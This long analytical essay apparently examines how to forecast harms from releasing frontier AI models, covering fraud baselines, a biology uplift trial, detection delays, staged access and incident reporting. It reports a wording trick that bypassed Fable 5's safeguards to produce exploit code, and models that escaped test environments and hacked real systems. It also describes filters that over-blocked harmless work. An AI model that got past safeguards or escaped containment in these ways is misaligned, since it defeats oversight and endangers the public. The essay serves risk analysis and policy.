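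The only deliberate misuse of Fable or Mythos that Anthropic's September report found was the Zhipu researchers' attempt to copy Fable's skills, and no public account of a criminal attack with either model seems to have appeared by early December. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the adjusted safeguards in Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor's in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the protection just as strong. That would mean the older filter was stopping a lot of harmless work, but if Anthropic is wrong, criminals now have easier access too.

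### Why nobody could check the forecast

Anthropic predicted that attackers would do serious damage if it released Mythos Preview to everybody. It withheld the model, so that prediction was never tested. Suppose one person believed that a general release would double the number of serious break-ins, and another believed it would change nothing. Crime figures after a general release would eventually have shown whose prediction was more accurate. With the model withheld, both would expect the same number of break-ins, so the figures could not give either of them a reason to change their mind.

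A bank finds out whether a customer repays only if it lends the money, so it doesn't learn which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A developer that withholds every model it considers dangerous will likewise collect data only on models it considers safe, so it can find out that it released a dangerous model but has no direct way to find out that it withheld a safe one.

The full release of GPT-2 eventually tested OpenAI's forecast. The general release of Fable 5 did not test the forecast for Mythos Preview in the same way, because Fable's safeguards block the abilities that worried Anthropic. A year with little harm could mean that the safeguards worked or that there was little danger to begin with. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, quoted by SC Media, called such protections speed bumps rather than barricades, because the underlying model still has the abilities.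 If someone bypassed the safeguards on a large scale, the results would test the forecast.

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is only partial evidence about the risk from Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 is a somewhat weaker model. The two scored about equally well on several cyber tests, and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch, which sceptics took as evidence that the fears were exaggerated. Epoch AI replied that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On newer and harder tests, the version that Anthropic's partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

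Outsiders may also gain access to a model that its developer withholds. In April, Anthropic was investigating a claim that someone had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a supplier, Capital Brief reported. Misuse of a leaked model would provide some of the missing evidence about harm.

The quiet months since April can't show whether Anthropic or its critics were right, but that doesn't mean Anthropic should have released the model to find out. Tests with realistic defences would provide better evidence, and AISI plans to build simulated networks with active monitoring and people or software responding to attacks.

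### A controlled trial in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial, the kind used to test new drugs, of one step in an AI-assisted biological attack. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best language models of the time, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory, with a harmless virus, on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

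The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. In the trial, AI made no detectable difference to the success rate. Nobody could check forecasts about Mythos Preview this way.

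The result is limited evidence of safety, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of people without AI. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore quite likely, and a very large one is unlikely, for these models and users.

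The researchers had chosen the models for their high scores on biology tests, but those scores didn't translate into success in the lab. Novices may not notice when an answer is wrong or know what to ask next. The models also often made mistakes in the task where participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching somebody do it.

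The trial covers only part of the capability link. The models' safety filters were off, so it doesn't show whether a malicious user could have got the same help from the public versions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials or carry out the whole process.

### Why the result may not hold for later models

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all of which were well over a year old by December 2026. Whether the result applies to a new model depends on which of the obstacles remain. One obstacle is smaller if the new model makes fewer mistakes with DNA. Users may also have become better at getting useful answers. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image.

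Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview suggest that some of this has changed. The company asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete laboratory plan for recreating a difficult virus, and graders counted the errors that would have made the plan fail, out of a possible 18. Biologists using Mythos Preview made 4.3 such errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, and they also did significantly better than people with only the internet. But only twelve people used Mythos Preview and six used the internet alone, and every plan had at least one of these errors. Biologists using Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, made 5.6 errors but had four days instead of three, so differences of this size may partly reflect how Anthropic ran the trials.

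These were also plans on paper, written by trained biologists, and the trial with novices gives reason to doubt that better plans lead to success in the laboratory. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574 and human experts averaged 0.221, but the models in Hong's trial also scored high on tests of this kind. Nobody can therefore conclude from the old trial that a new model is safe, or from the new scores that it is dangerous. Somebody would have to repeat the laboratory trial with the new model. The practical work in the original trial took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months later, whereas OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model.

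Safeguards on access to a model can block dangerous requests, but one that passes its tests before release can still fail afterwards without anyone noticing. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. But in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its automatic filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It then had to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

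### Which links the tests observed

The table compares the main tests in the three cases. "Inferred" means the researchers did not observe the link, so a forecaster has to estimate it from other evidence.

| Link | Fraud (Mai and colleagues) | Cyberattack (tests of Mythos Preview) | Biology (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Partly observed: written advice and materials, with no search-engine control group | Observed: real software flaws and simulated networks, compared with older models | Partly observed: novices in a real laboratory, compared with a control group |
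| Access | Partly observed: simple attempts to get around safeguards | Inferred | Inferred: safety filters were off |
| Use | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Failed defences | Inferred | Partly observed: real flaws, but no active defenders | Inferred |

Only the biology study compared people who had a model with similar people who did not, which is the comparison needed to measure a marginal effect. The fraud study has the best evidence on access. The cyber tests are strongest on capability, and they cover both ordinary break-ins and unprecedented attacks. The quality of the tests therefore doesn't match the usual labels, which would lead readers to expect the best evidence for fraud and the worst for biology.

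None of the tests observed criminals using a model, and a developer can hardly arrange that before a release. Even when Anthropic investigates a real attack, it has to estimate how much faster, larger or deeper AI made the attack. For fraud and ordinary cybercrime, a forecaster can at least use crime records to help estimate the steps between a model's abilities and actual harm that the tests leave out.

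## How far a known level of crime narrows the forecast

Someone forecasting fraud from a new model can start from the current amount of fraud, but there is no such baseline for an engineered epidemic. To see how much the baseline narrows the forecast, suppose a forecaster estimates one harm of each kind and puts a range on every guess. The guesses in this comparison illustrate how errors combine and don't describe any real model.

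### The fraud forecast

For an amplified harm, the loss that a release adds is the baseline, B, multiplied by the proportional change that the release causes, g:

added loss = B × g

In 2025, victims reported $17.7 billion in online fraud losses to the FBI, which can serve as B. The value of g is a guess. Suppose the forecaster's best guess is that the release would raise fraud losses by 2%, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 0.2% and 20%. The added loss is then $17.7 billion × 0.02 = $354 million a year, with a range from $35 million to $3.5 billion. Both ends of the range differ from the best guess by a factor of 10.

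This treats B as exact, but it is uncertain. Random error is tiny, since chance would typically move a count of 452,868 fraud complaints by only about 0.15%. But the baseline is a forecast for the year after the release, and the 2025 figure only stands in for it. Fraud losses were $13.7 billion in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Reveals “Staggering” $16.6bn Lost to Cybercrime in 2024*, so they grew by 29% in 2025. Two more years at that pace would make the true baseline 1.7 times the 2025 figure. Suppose, again for illustration, that B could be wrong by a factor of 2 either way.

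The combined uncertainty is less than a factor of 20, because the two guesses are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, the forecaster can take the natural logarithm of each factor, square both, add them, take the square root and convert back:

√((ln 10)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 2.40, and e^2.40 ≈ 11

The added loss is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 11 either way. Crime statistics measure B, the level of crime, which contributes least to this uncertainty. Knowing B exactly would only reduce the factor to 10.

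Better surveys of unreported fraud would be well worth having if B were much less certain. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* puts true losses from online crime in 2025 at about seven times reported losses. That estimate is rough, but it can serve as an extreme case. If B were uncertain by a factor of 7, the combined factor would be about 20, and knowing B exactly would halve it. Even then, g would be the larger source of error.

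### A harm with no past cases

For a novel harm, the expected added loss is the extra yearly probability multiplied by the severity. With the extra 1 in 10,000 chance of a biological attack from the earlier invented example and an assumed cost of $100 billion, the expected added loss is $10 million a year.

We can learn very little about the probability from the record of past years. Statisticians use the "rule of three" when they have seen no cases of something. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of n patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A trial of 1,500 patients without a case would therefore suggest that the side effect affects fewer than 1 patient in 500, but it would not show that the drug never causes it.

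The same reasoning works for events over time. The public has had capable chatbots for four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and nobody is known to have caused a catastrophic epidemic with a model's help. If such attacks happened at an average rate of 0.75 a year, we would expect three in four years, and the chance of seeing none would be e^−3, or about 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.75 a year, or one attack every 16 months. Hardly anybody was predicting a rate that high.

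The rule gives no lower bound. The true rate could be once in ten years or once in a million, and four quiet years can't do much to settle disagreements between forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Four quiet years would have had a 96% probability if the yearly chance had been 1%, and a 99.98% probability if it had been 0.005%. Bringing the upper bound down to 0.3% would take about a thousand quiet years with no change in technology.

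Estimates of how much AI adds also still differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times the illustrative 1 in 10,000, although it describes the effect of an ability that many models might share, not of one release. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

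It therefore seems reasonable, for illustration, to let the probability be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. If the severity could also be wrong by a factor of 10, the same formula gives a combined factor of about 172, so the $10 million could be anything from $58,000 to $1.7 billion.

Even this may be too narrow, because the errors in probability and severity may not be independent. For example, a model that could discover new viruses might make an attack both more likely to succeed and more deadly. If the two errors always had the same direction and size, the combined factor would be 1,000.

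### Why the average depends on rare extremes

These calculations treat each unknown quantity as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The forecaster thinks the true value is as likely to be ten times the best guess as a tenth of it. The best guess is the median, so the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower.

The mean is higher than the median because multiplying a number by ten moves it much further than dividing it by ten. If the added fraud loss were equally likely to be $35 million or $3.5 billion, the average would be almost $1.8 billion, not $354 million. For a lognormal quantity, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. If the 90% range runs from the median divided by some factor to the median multiplied by that factor, σ equals ln(factor)/1.645.

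The mean is about 3 times the median for the fraud forecast (σ = 1.46) and about 134 times for the biological forecast (σ = 3.13). The ratio grows quickly because the formula squares σ.

The expected fraud loss is then about $1.0 billion a year, and the expected loss from biological attack is about $1.3 billion, even though its median was 35 times smaller than that of fraud. A decision-maker who compares expected losses instead of medians would therefore worry slightly more about the attack than about the fraud.

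But most of the $1.3 billion comes from outcomes that nobody has any data on. The worst 1% of possibilities account for 79% of the expected loss from biological attack, compared with 19% for fraud. If the forecaster ruled out the worst 1% of possibilities for each harm, the expected loss from biological attack would drop to about $0.3 billion, and fraud would have the larger expected loss, at about $0.8 billion.

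The lognormal shape is a convenient assumption, but it allows the yearly probability of an attack to exceed 100%. In this example, capping the probability at 100% would lower the expected loss by about a fifth without any new evidence about terrorists or viruses.

The same difficulty appears in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which uses the history of natural epidemics to estimate how many people a deliberate one might kill. Most of its methods gave averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

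Ordinary cybercrime has extremes too. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks, each with a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they asked nine security experts how AI would change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They then drew thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges to get a distribution of yearly losses.

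The mean of that distribution was above its 75th percentile because a minority of very bad outcomes pulled it up. In a lognormal distribution, this happens only if the 90% range extends more than a factor of about 9 either side of the median. The illustrative factor of 11 for fraud therefore looks reasonable. However, Murray and colleagues warn that their figures are tentative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

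### What past growth can rule out

A forecaster can use crime figures both for B and as a rough check on large values of g, because they show how fast losses have grown. Reported losses from all internet crime rose by 26% in 2025, and losses from fraud alone rose by 29%, or $4.0 billion. If one release had raised that year's fraud losses by 20%, it would have accounted for nearly three quarters of the increase. If four equally important releases had together caused all the growth, with nothing else changing, each would have raised fraud losses by less than 7%.

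If the check could rule out any g above 29% in the fraud example, it would remove only the top 3% of possibilities but lower the expected loss by about 30%. Knowing B exactly would lower it by only 8%. Information about the trend therefore helps the forecaster more than knowing the exact level.

Knowing the level of crime doesn't help with small effects. Reported losses from all internet crime grew by 64% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and by only 21% in 2023. Growth varies so much that nobody could detect the effect of a model that added 2%. Past growth also gives no lower bound for g, just as the quiet years give no lower bound for the risk of an epidemic. But the upper bound is much tighter for fraud. The bound of 29% is about 15 times the best guess for g, while the bound of 0.75 attacks a year is 250 times the forecasters' median of 0.3%.

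The $893 million in complaints that mention AI is about 5% of reported fraud losses, but g for all existing models together could be higher or lower than 5%. The figure is too high because some of those victims would have lost their money to a fraudster without AI, and too low because the label misses some fraud that used AI. Nobody knows which error is larger.

The growth check can fail when trends offset each other. Suppose new tools had raised fraud by 50% in 2025 while better defences cut it by 14%. The total would still have grown by only 29%, so the forecaster would wrongly have ruled out a 50% effect from the tools. Real defences are large enough to matter. Operation Level Up, in which the FBI warns people who are being drawn into cryptocurrency scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024, compared with the $354 million in the example.

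AI may also help defend against fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared how models and ordinary people advised investors about opportunities that might be fraudulent. The models warned more consistently than the people did and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, did not hold back warnings from investors who were already convinced. About 30% of small private investors in the United States already use AI tools to choose or change their investments. A new model could therefore reduce some kinds of fraud. That would make g negative, which a lognormal forecast rules out.

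A jump in capability can also defeat the check because a new model might remove a limit that held back criminals in the past. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, depends heavily on human labour. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia commit most of it, forcing trafficked people to run the scams. UN investigators, cited in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), estimate that hundreds of thousands of people have been forced to do such work there and in other countries. If models could replace them, a gang could expand without finding, housing and guarding more workers. Researchers have already built voice agents that carry out common phone scams from start to finish.

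There is some evidence that AI had not changed this work very much in the years the crime figures cover. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides discussions on Dread, an underground forum, into six stages of fraud. It found only 8 AI-related events in the stages where criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money, the earliest of them 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Criminals don't discuss everything they do on a forum, so this is weak evidence about use. But if it is right, the growth figures mostly describe a time when AI helped with preparation, and they can't set an upper limit on the harm from a model that also helps with the later stages.

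*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) tested 16 models in a simulated social network where AI agents tried to defraud other users. More capable models generally succeeded more often, and most models rarely refused. Real victims and banks may be harder to fool than simulated ones, but the result suggests that g could rise with general ability even if nobody trains a model for fraud.

### When the gap closes

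The table shows how the difference between factors of 11 and 172 depends on the inputs. Each input range is illustrative and means "wrong by up to this factor either way, with 90% confidence".

| Forecast | Ranges for the inputs | Combined factor | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, model much like its predecessor | Baseline 2, change 3 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Fraud, main example | Baseline 2, change 10 | 11 | 2.9 |
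| Fraud, model far beyond its predecessor | Baseline 2, change 100 | 105 | 55 |
| Biological attack, better evidence on probability | Probability 10, severity 10 | 26 | 7 |
| Biological attack, main example | Probability 100, severity 10 | 172 | 134 |

If a new model does about as well as the old one in tests, and people use it for much the same things, allowing for a factor of 3 either way in the change in fraud may be enough. For a model far beyond its predecessor, the forecaster might have to allow for a change of anywhere from 0.02% to 200%. The $354 million could then be as little as $3 million or as much as $37 billion. Knowing the baseline exactly would reduce the combined factor only from 105 to 100. That forecast would be almost as uncertain as the main biological example, and much more uncertain than a biological forecast with better evidence.

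Murray and colleagues found the same pattern. When their experts were asked to assume that AI could solve harder test problems, they disagreed more about how it would change quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack. At the hardest level, the hypothetical model could solve every exercise in Cybench and in a second set of tests. In October 2025 the best model on Cybench solved 55% of the exercises, and six months later Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic used. At least on Cybench, developers are now close to the level where the experts' forecasts differed most.

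Data on biological risk can also narrow the gap. Righetti multiplied six quantities: the number of people with suitable training and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could do so despite screening and police, the share who would want to, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. There is good data on some of these. Governments count graduates, and historians have recorded the deaths in many natural epidemics.

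Righetti's central estimate was that lone attackers without further help from AI would cause 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. This range spans a factor of about 15 either way, only a little wider than the illustrative fraud forecast. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave a wider range, with a factor of about 26. Forecasters may be able to use evidence from related harms even when a novel harm has no past cases.

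But these ranges may be too narrow. Righetti rates the evidence as low for three of the six quantities: success in the laboratory, the wish to cause an epidemic, and the chance that an attack spreads. If the estimators are overconfident, the range will be too narrow even if they multiply correctly. Even a skilled breakdown covers only the route it describes, and Righetti leaves out attacks by states and the use of anthrax.

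Laboratory trials could narrow the biological forecast further. When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters that AI had not measurably helped novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the median risk for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the forecasts moved noticeably closer together. The forecasters may have agreed more partly because they saw one another's answers, which can make forecasts more alike without making them more accurate. Still, the trial gave them evidence about one of the steps toward an attack without waiting for an attack to happen.

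### What follows for the three views

People who give more weight to counted harms are right that fraud is usually easier to forecast. In the main example, the combined factor is 11 instead of 172, and past growth can be used to check the most alarming claims. But a narrow range doesn't make a harm large, so a decision-maker also needs to consider where the range lies. Righetti estimated that AI able to help science graduates make viruses and plan attacks would add 12,000 expected deaths a year if nobody put safeguards in place. Valued in money, that is about $100 billion, nearly 300 times the $354 million from fraud. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since the first concerns a worldwide scenario and the second an invented effect on losses reported in the United States.

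The crime count contributes little to a forecast of the harm from a release, because nobody has counted the change that the release will cause. This supports the view that every harm is a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecasts equally good. It is easier to set bounds on the proportional change in fraud than on the probability of an unprecedented attack. Expected losses also need careful interpretation, because a very high expected loss from a novel harm may come almost entirely from what the forecaster assumes about the worst 1% of outcomes.

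The results best fit the view that some inferences reach further than others, but that view doesn't support a fixed ranking of harms. A developer would need to work out the forecast ranges again for each release. If its tests show a large jump in the abilities that fraudsters need, it should widen the range for fraud, no matter how many years of crime figures it has.

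## What can be learned and corrected after release

A developer that releases a model on a bad forecast may still discover the error in time to act. This is more likely with fraud than with catastrophe, though the advantage is smaller in practice than in the arithmetic. Frauds happen every day, so a forecast that was too low should soon be exposed, whereas a bad forecast of a rare disaster may go unnoticed until the disaster happens. Some people see this as the lasting difference between the two.

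### How long a wrong forecast stays hidden

The 22,364 AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025 come to about 61 a day. Suppose a developer expects its release to leave this number unchanged, and it actually rises by 10%. Daily counts go up and down by chance, so analysts need a fair number of complaints before they can tell. A common standard is 5% significance, which means a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means catching a real change four times out of five. For a proportional rise r, the number of complaints they need is roughly

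n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / r²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the two standards. With r = 0.1, n is 784, and that many complaints arrive in about 13 days.

Since the formula squares r, a rise half as large takes four times as long to detect. A 5% rise would take 51 days. A 2% rise, the best guess in the illustrative fraud forecast, would take 320 days, and a 1% rise would take three and a half years.

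If a release doubles the risk of a catastrophe that happens once in a hundred years on average, then r = 1, and analysts would have to wait 784 years, the time in which they would expect 7.84 catastrophes at the old rate. The formula is crude for such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives more than a thousand years. Even a catastrophe in the first year would be weak statistical evidence, because it would be only about twice as likely if the risk had doubled. Someone who had thought a doubling as likely as no change would now put the odds at two to one in favor of a doubling.

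Investigators could learn much more from the attack itself, for instance by finding the attacker's conversations with the model, but only after people had died. One well-documented case can establish what a model contributed even when a count of attacks cannot.

Rare disasters can also have more frequent precursors. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic responded by moving around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could go back. So a company changed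 course over loss of control, a supposedly speculative harm, without waiting for a catastrophe. The escapes are a warning, but they can't be used to estimate how often catastrophes will happen, because nobody knows how many escapes to expect for each catastrophe, and Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards as part of a test.

### What stretches the 13 days

The calculation depends on three assumptions that are false in practice: that complaints arrive as soon as the crimes happen, that the baseline is known and flat, and that the counts vary only by chance.

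The 13 days begin only when complaints about the new crimes start arriving. For a slow investment scam, that could easily be eight months after the fraudster first tries the model.

Victims also have to recognise AI, because the FBI's label depends on the complaint mentioning it. Suppose 20% of victims of AI-assisted crime mention it today. If a better model makes fakes harder to spot and that share drops to 18%, a 10% rise in AI-assisted crime would appear in the figures as a 1% fall. Publicity could instead inflate the figures by leading more people to blame AI for ordinary scams.

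If AI-related complaints were already growing by 30% a year, they would rise by 10% in a little over four months even without a new model. Analysts can adjust for a steady trend, but they have only one year of figures to estimate it from. Complaints probably also come in bursts, such as when one gang sends out a wave of messages. If these bursts made the variance of the counts five times what chance alone would produce, the 13 days would become 64.

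By then, other models are on the market. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after Astra, and in between, Anthropic was also offering security professionals Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. An analyst who found a clear rise in fraud that autumn could not have told from the totals which of these models, if any, was responsible. A developer's records could help trace particular crimes to its model, but they rarely include the victims' losses.

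Detecting an effect on fraud would therefore realistically take many months, perhaps a year, which is still far less than a thousand years. A small effect may never be detected.

### Ways to correct a release

Early detection helps only if someone can then reduce the harm. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can do this in several ways, each with its own requirements.

Usage monitoring requires the developer to see the conversations and recognise a crime in them. It fails where a reseller stores nothing, and it works poorly against a romance scam in which each message looks innocent. A ban lasts only if the developer can recognise the same person under a new name. The operator who supplied Claude to scientists in unsupported countries was back within days of a ban. To tighten filters, the developer needs a description of the misuse precise enough to separate it from legitimate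 work. Withdrawing the model requires none of this, but it removes access for everybody.

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way of wording requests that got past the safeguards. The model identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Their report prompted the government to ban foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everybody for 19 days. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

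In the meantime Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what goes into and comes out of the model. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Quick corrections typically have this drawback, since a filter strict enough to catch nearly everything dangerous will also catch many harmless requests.

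The evidence came from researchers who looked for a weakness and found it within three days, not from crime statistics. The episode doesn't establish that the original forecast was wrong. When Anthropic repeated the demonstration with other models, every one it tried could write the same code, including the small Haiku 4.5, so the bypass may have given criminals nothing new. But Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had judged the version without these safeguards too dangerous for the public, so if people can easily get around them, Fable could be dangerous as well.

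Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how much a given bypass unlocks. A narrow bypass unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5 by the end of June. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. The first criterion is close to a marginal effect, and anyone can test it on the day they learn of the bypass.

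### Project Glasswing as staged access

With staged access, some of the learning happens before general release. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, and the first stage of access was inside the company. Staff could widely use an early version from February 24, 2026, after Anthropic had reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours, the first time it had held such a review. The next stage, Project Glasswing, came six weeks later.

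Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access to the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and planned to test new safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model, where a failure would do less damage.

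The programme was meant to provide protection as much as evidence. Criminals who later obtained a similar model would be unable to use the flaws that partners had already repaired. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws. At one partner bank, the model also helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after somebody had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Although this is a single case, it shows that a model can reduce fraud.

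Repairs went much more slowly. Part of the project scanned open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws in this software, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found that 9.8% of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger had reached a maintainer and 0.8% were fixed. The ledger includes findings that nobody had yet checked, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the May figures. Of the findings that had reached a maintainer, about 8% were fixed.

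Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complains that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without the details. Anthropic has a fair reason for secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But the secrecy means outsiders can't judge for themselves how much protection the delay has provided.

The protection is also temporary. When Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Any flaws that maintainers have not fixed by then will be open to attack, even if Anthropic never releases its own model.

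Anthropic later widened access in a different way, which it described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). More customers can have Mythos 5 scan their software, but they get back only findings and suggested repairs and can't give the model instructions directly. This makes misuse harder, but it also makes the customers' behaviour even less informative about what a criminal would do with the model. In October the company replaced the single group of partners with three tiers of access for security professionals.

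### What vetted users can and cannot reveal

Partners ran Mythos Preview on real systems, where they could see how often it raised false alarms and how long repairs took. They discovered that finding flaws had become easier than fixing them, which matters for any forecast of what attackers could do. Partners can also report when safeguards interfere with legitimate work.

Limited releases provide almost no evidence of how many criminals would want the model or what they would try. If one in 10,000 people who sign up for a model would use it for serious crime, a random group of 200 users would have a 98% chance of including none of them. Anthropic chose the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing for their trustworthiness, not at random, so they could be expected to behave well whether a general release would have been harmless or disastrous.

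The partners had little reason to attack the model's safeguards either. The plan to test new safeguards on an Opus model is more useful for finding weaknesses, because members of the public, including criminals, could try to break them. Even then, people may try harder to break the safeguards on a stronger model.

It is also unclear how much the evidence influenced the decision to widen access. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of such a model. It released Fable 5 a week later. The release is consistent with that statement, because Anthropic made Fable's filters strong by making them less precise, and they blocked a lot of legitimate security work. Still, Anthropic based the decision on a judgement about filters that the public had not yet used.

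### The pause of November 2026

By autumn, that judgement had become less favourable. In his November 30 essay, quoted by Johnson, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company had also limited internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

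The pause on general release is separate from the training delay described in the same essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted this delay. The pause on general release depends on the classifiers and has no fixed length in the passage Johnson quotes.

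A pause of this kind provides protection but hardly any evidence about crime. During the pause, Anthropic can learn whether its filters work against its own testers. That may be the right thing to wait for, since the company can check it in weeks.

Anthropic can also easily reverse a decision to hold the models back. If the filters turn out to have been good enough, the company can release the models late, having lost sales and deprived users of some benefits. A mistaken release can be much harder to undo. This is a reason to pause when in doubt, but a limited one. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a long pause by one company may mostly send users, including criminals, to another.

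### What developers have to report

Rules on incident reporting could, in principle, speed up this learning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

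The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

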